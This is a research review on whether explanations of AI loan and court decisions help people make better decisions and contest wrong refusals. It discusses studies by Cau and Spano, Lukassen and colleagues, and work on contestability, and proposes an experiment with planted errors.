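### Whether people make better decisions

In many experiments the participant plays the lender instead of the borrower. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 online volunteers with little experience of lending to approve or reject loan requests. They practised on eight requests, learning the right answer after each one, then decided eight more without feedback for a bonus of 12 pence per correct answer.

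Everyone saw the applicant's details. One group had no AI help. A second group also saw a model's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its general accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this with one kind of explanation added:

- a bar chart of SHAP values
- a rule found by Anchors
- three counterfactual versions of the applicant
- three similar past applicants

The researchers expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but its result did not meet the standard they had set, a p-value below 0.01. A p-value that low means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the explanation had no effect. The p-value was 0.035 for the SHAP chart and 0.015 for the counterfactuals. The Anchors rules and the similar applicants showed no sign of an effect.

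The researchers told participants that the AI was 83 per cent accurate but chose requests on which it was wrong three times out of eight, so participants had good reason to question it. The next table shows how often those with AI help agreed with it.

| AI's recommendation | AI's confidence | Was the AI right? | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | High | Yes | 90% |
| Reject | High | Yes | 85% |
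| Approve | Low | Yes | 71% |
| Approve | Low | Yes | 56% |
| Reject | Low | Yes | 44% |
| Approve | High | No | 85% |
| Reject | High | No | 73% |
| Approve | Low | No | 72% |

In the second-last row, the case closest to a wrongly refused loan, the AI confidently recommended rejecting someone who should have been approved, and 73 per cent of participants agreed. When its confidence was low, they agreed with the wrong approval at least as often as with either of the correct ones. Participants responded to the AI's confidence but had little ability to tell when it was wrong.

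In an unplanned analysis, Cau and Spano then separated the requests the AI got right from those it got wrong. They conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy overall but sometimes confused people when the AI was right. Their figures may have a simpler interpretation. If wrong recommendations are the reference case in their model, as seems likely, the counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong (a log-odds effect of 0.87) and hardly changed them when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). This would be encouraging for contestation, because people would be making fewer mistakes where the AI misled them. But a new study would have to confirm it, because testing enough combinations after an experiment will produce some results that look impressive by chance.

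The loan volunteers rated the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart, but readers in the alcohol experiment were happiest with counterfactuals. The presentation probably explains much of this difference. The alcohol app gave one sentence about one changed feature, while the loan volunteers had to compare three altered applicants with the original across eleven features. How easy people find an explanation also seems to depend on what they can compare it with, and the alcohol experiment had no chart.

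People who saw explanations ranked the applicant's details as more important to their decision than the explanation or the information about the AI. This is a reason to include the recorded facts in a payload even if nobody asks for them. It also makes the results hard to apply to refusal letters, which usually omit the facts that every participant had.

Other studies disagree about whether explanations improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people predicted incomes with help from an AI. Participants were right 63 per cent of the time on average and the AI 75 per cent. Explaining individual predictions did not significantly improve their joint accuracy, and if anything lowered it. The explanations also did not help people judge when to trust the AI.

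An earlier study by Lai and Tan found that explanations helped people detect deception. The 2020 paper attributes the difference in findings to the gap in ability between people and the AI. In Lai and Tan's task, the AI was far better than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would raise their accuracy, even if they learned nothing about when it was wrong. That kind of improvement doesn't help a refused applicant whose case the AI got wrong.

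### When the reader is a language model

Few people can read the charts, and fluent prose might solve that problem. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using accounts of SHAP values written by language models. In an earlier study, such accounts scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence. However, the new experiments used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers.

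The written accounts explained predictions of a French household's weekly electricity use. In the first of five tasks, the reading models had to judge how far off a prediction was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the SHAP values and general accuracy figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the written account. The difference is not significant, but the uncertainty allows for a modest benefit or harm, so the result doesn't prove that the written account had no effect.

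The accounts did not improve accuracy on the other four tasks either. When the inputs were unlike anything in the training data, the accounts seemed to make the reading models worse at detecting unreliable predictions. Lukassen and colleagues also report that text raised the models' confidence whether or not it had useful content. In the first task, though, most of the rise in confidence came from the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and the prose added very little.

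This is a warning to a lender that might use one language model to check another's refusals, but it is not direct evidence about applicants. The paper also cites several studies of people with similar findings. In one, users were as satisfied with explanations that had no real content as with ones they could act on. In another, people who saw LIME or SHAP output made less accurate decisions than people who had only the raw data.

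### Whether people appeal

The Court of Justice reasoned in *CK* that people need an explanation to contest a decision, but an explanation may also make them less inclined to contest it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

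*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports that participants' average intention to appeal was 5.26 on a seven-point scale when they received no explanation, 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. Their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. Much of the gain in trust seemed to come from feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

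The researchers present the drop in appeals mainly as good news for courts. Whether it is good for the people concerned depends on which appeals disappear. The next table uses a hypothetical lender that refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and compares two explanations that reduce appeals by the same amount.

| | No explanation | Explanation exposes errors | Explanation only reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
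| Appeals against the 100 wrong refusals | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Appeals against the 900 correct refusals | 450 | 220 | 270 |
| **All appeals** | **500** | **300** | **300** |

Researchers could not tell the second column from the third by the average intention to appeal. The letter in version A could easily have the effect shown in the third column. Its three reasons are true, and an applicant who trusts the lender more after reading them has less cause to ask about anything else. A lender that judged its letters by the number of complaints would consider this effect a success.

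The experiment also measured what people said they would do after imagining a ruling. Someone who has actually lost a case has more reason to appeal but must also find the time, the money and the right form.

### What people need in order to appeal

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) drew on submissions that organisations such as Microsoft and the information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, made to a consultation. According to the submissions, a person must first learn that there has been a decision and that they can contest it. They then need enough of an explanation to judge whether to do so, a way into the review process, and notice of the new result, which they may be able to contest in turn. Even a perfect list of reasons helps only with judging whether to contest. Schmude et al. (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, include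 the available ways to contest a decision among the things an explanation can tell people.

These are mostly organisations' and researchers' views of what refused people need. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues observed that little was known about how to build a contestation process around the needs of the people affected. They set out to identify those needs in a scenario where software detects illegal holiday rentals.

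Many people also rely on someone else to make their case. *Contestability on the Margins*, a paper on public service decisions, recommends more resources for the intermediaries who help applicants. It also suggests that systems ask applicants whether they want to be put in touch with someone, instead of just printing contact details.

The paper makes two further suggestions that would suit the invented case. The first is that software could ask for more information when an application is close to the threshold. In version A, a score of 60 against a pass mark of 65 might prompt the lender to check the applicant's details before refusing. The second is that an explanation could point out which information the person should put in context for an appeal, such as two missed payments that fell during a hospital stay. Either would be much easier for an adviser to work with than a reason code.

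### Caseworkers and other professional readers

A caseworker reading the same payload may know the policy well and have seen hundreds of similar files, but doesn't know firsthand when the applicant's job began. If the payload wrongly lists 7 months of employment, the applicant would notice at once, but the caseworker would see nothing unusual unless the file also contained a conflicting date.

The loan experiment gives only a rough idea of how caseworkers would behave. Its participants were new to lending, and they were told the right answer to every practice case. A real lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid, so its staff have much less chance to learn from mistaken refusals. But knowledge of the subject may make some explanations more useful. Cau and Spano cite an experiment on predicting reoffending in which charts of each feature's contribution had more of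 the desired effects when readers already had some.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from following a system too closely. Binns and colleagues cite earlier research, mainly on expert users, that found excessive reliance on software in some settings and unwarranted distrust in others. Their own result about repeated exposure may also apply to caseworkers. If volunteers stop responding to the style of an explanation within 12 cases, a caseworker who sees the same format all day may too. This is a guess based on laypeople's fairness ratings, and it would need testing on staff with a real workload.

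### Comparing the forms on errors people could find

Warren and colleagues cite a study of how well people spot unfair treatment in individual cases. People did better when told how an input would have to change to alter the decision than when shown lists of influential inputs, similar cases or group statistics. This supports the argument for counterfactual statements, but it is indirect evidence about which form helps people detect mistakes, because unfair treatment by a model is a different problem from a wrong entry in a file.

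The other result concerns people's opinions. Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked people which of five explanations of a loan decision would best help someone contest it. A combination of a counterfactual statement and weighted inputs came first with 29 per cent, followed by weighted inputs alone with 21 per cent. A counterfactual statement alone got 17 per cent. An even split would give each option 20 per cent, so people had no strong shared view. They agreed more on which explanation they preferred overall, with 43 per cent choosing the combination.

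None of these studies compares how often people successfully contest a decision when given ranked factors, rule references or structured reason objects. The 2025 loan experiment comes closest because it included SHAP values and rules, but these were Anchors rules, which summarise a model's behaviour, not clauses that the lender applied. No group received a record of where each fact came from, and nobody could appeal.

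A direct test could give each participant a short life history that includes 19 months in a job, followed by a refusal in one of the three forms. Some refusals would contain a planted error, such as stating 7 months instead of 19, and others would be correct. The researchers would count how many people found the error, how many appealed, and how many of the appeals persuaded a reviewer with realistic powers. The correct refusals would show whether a form helps people decide when to appeal or just encourages everyone to complain. The test would probably make all three forms look more effective than they are, because participants would have read the true figure minutes earlier, while a real applicant may not remember exactly when a job began.
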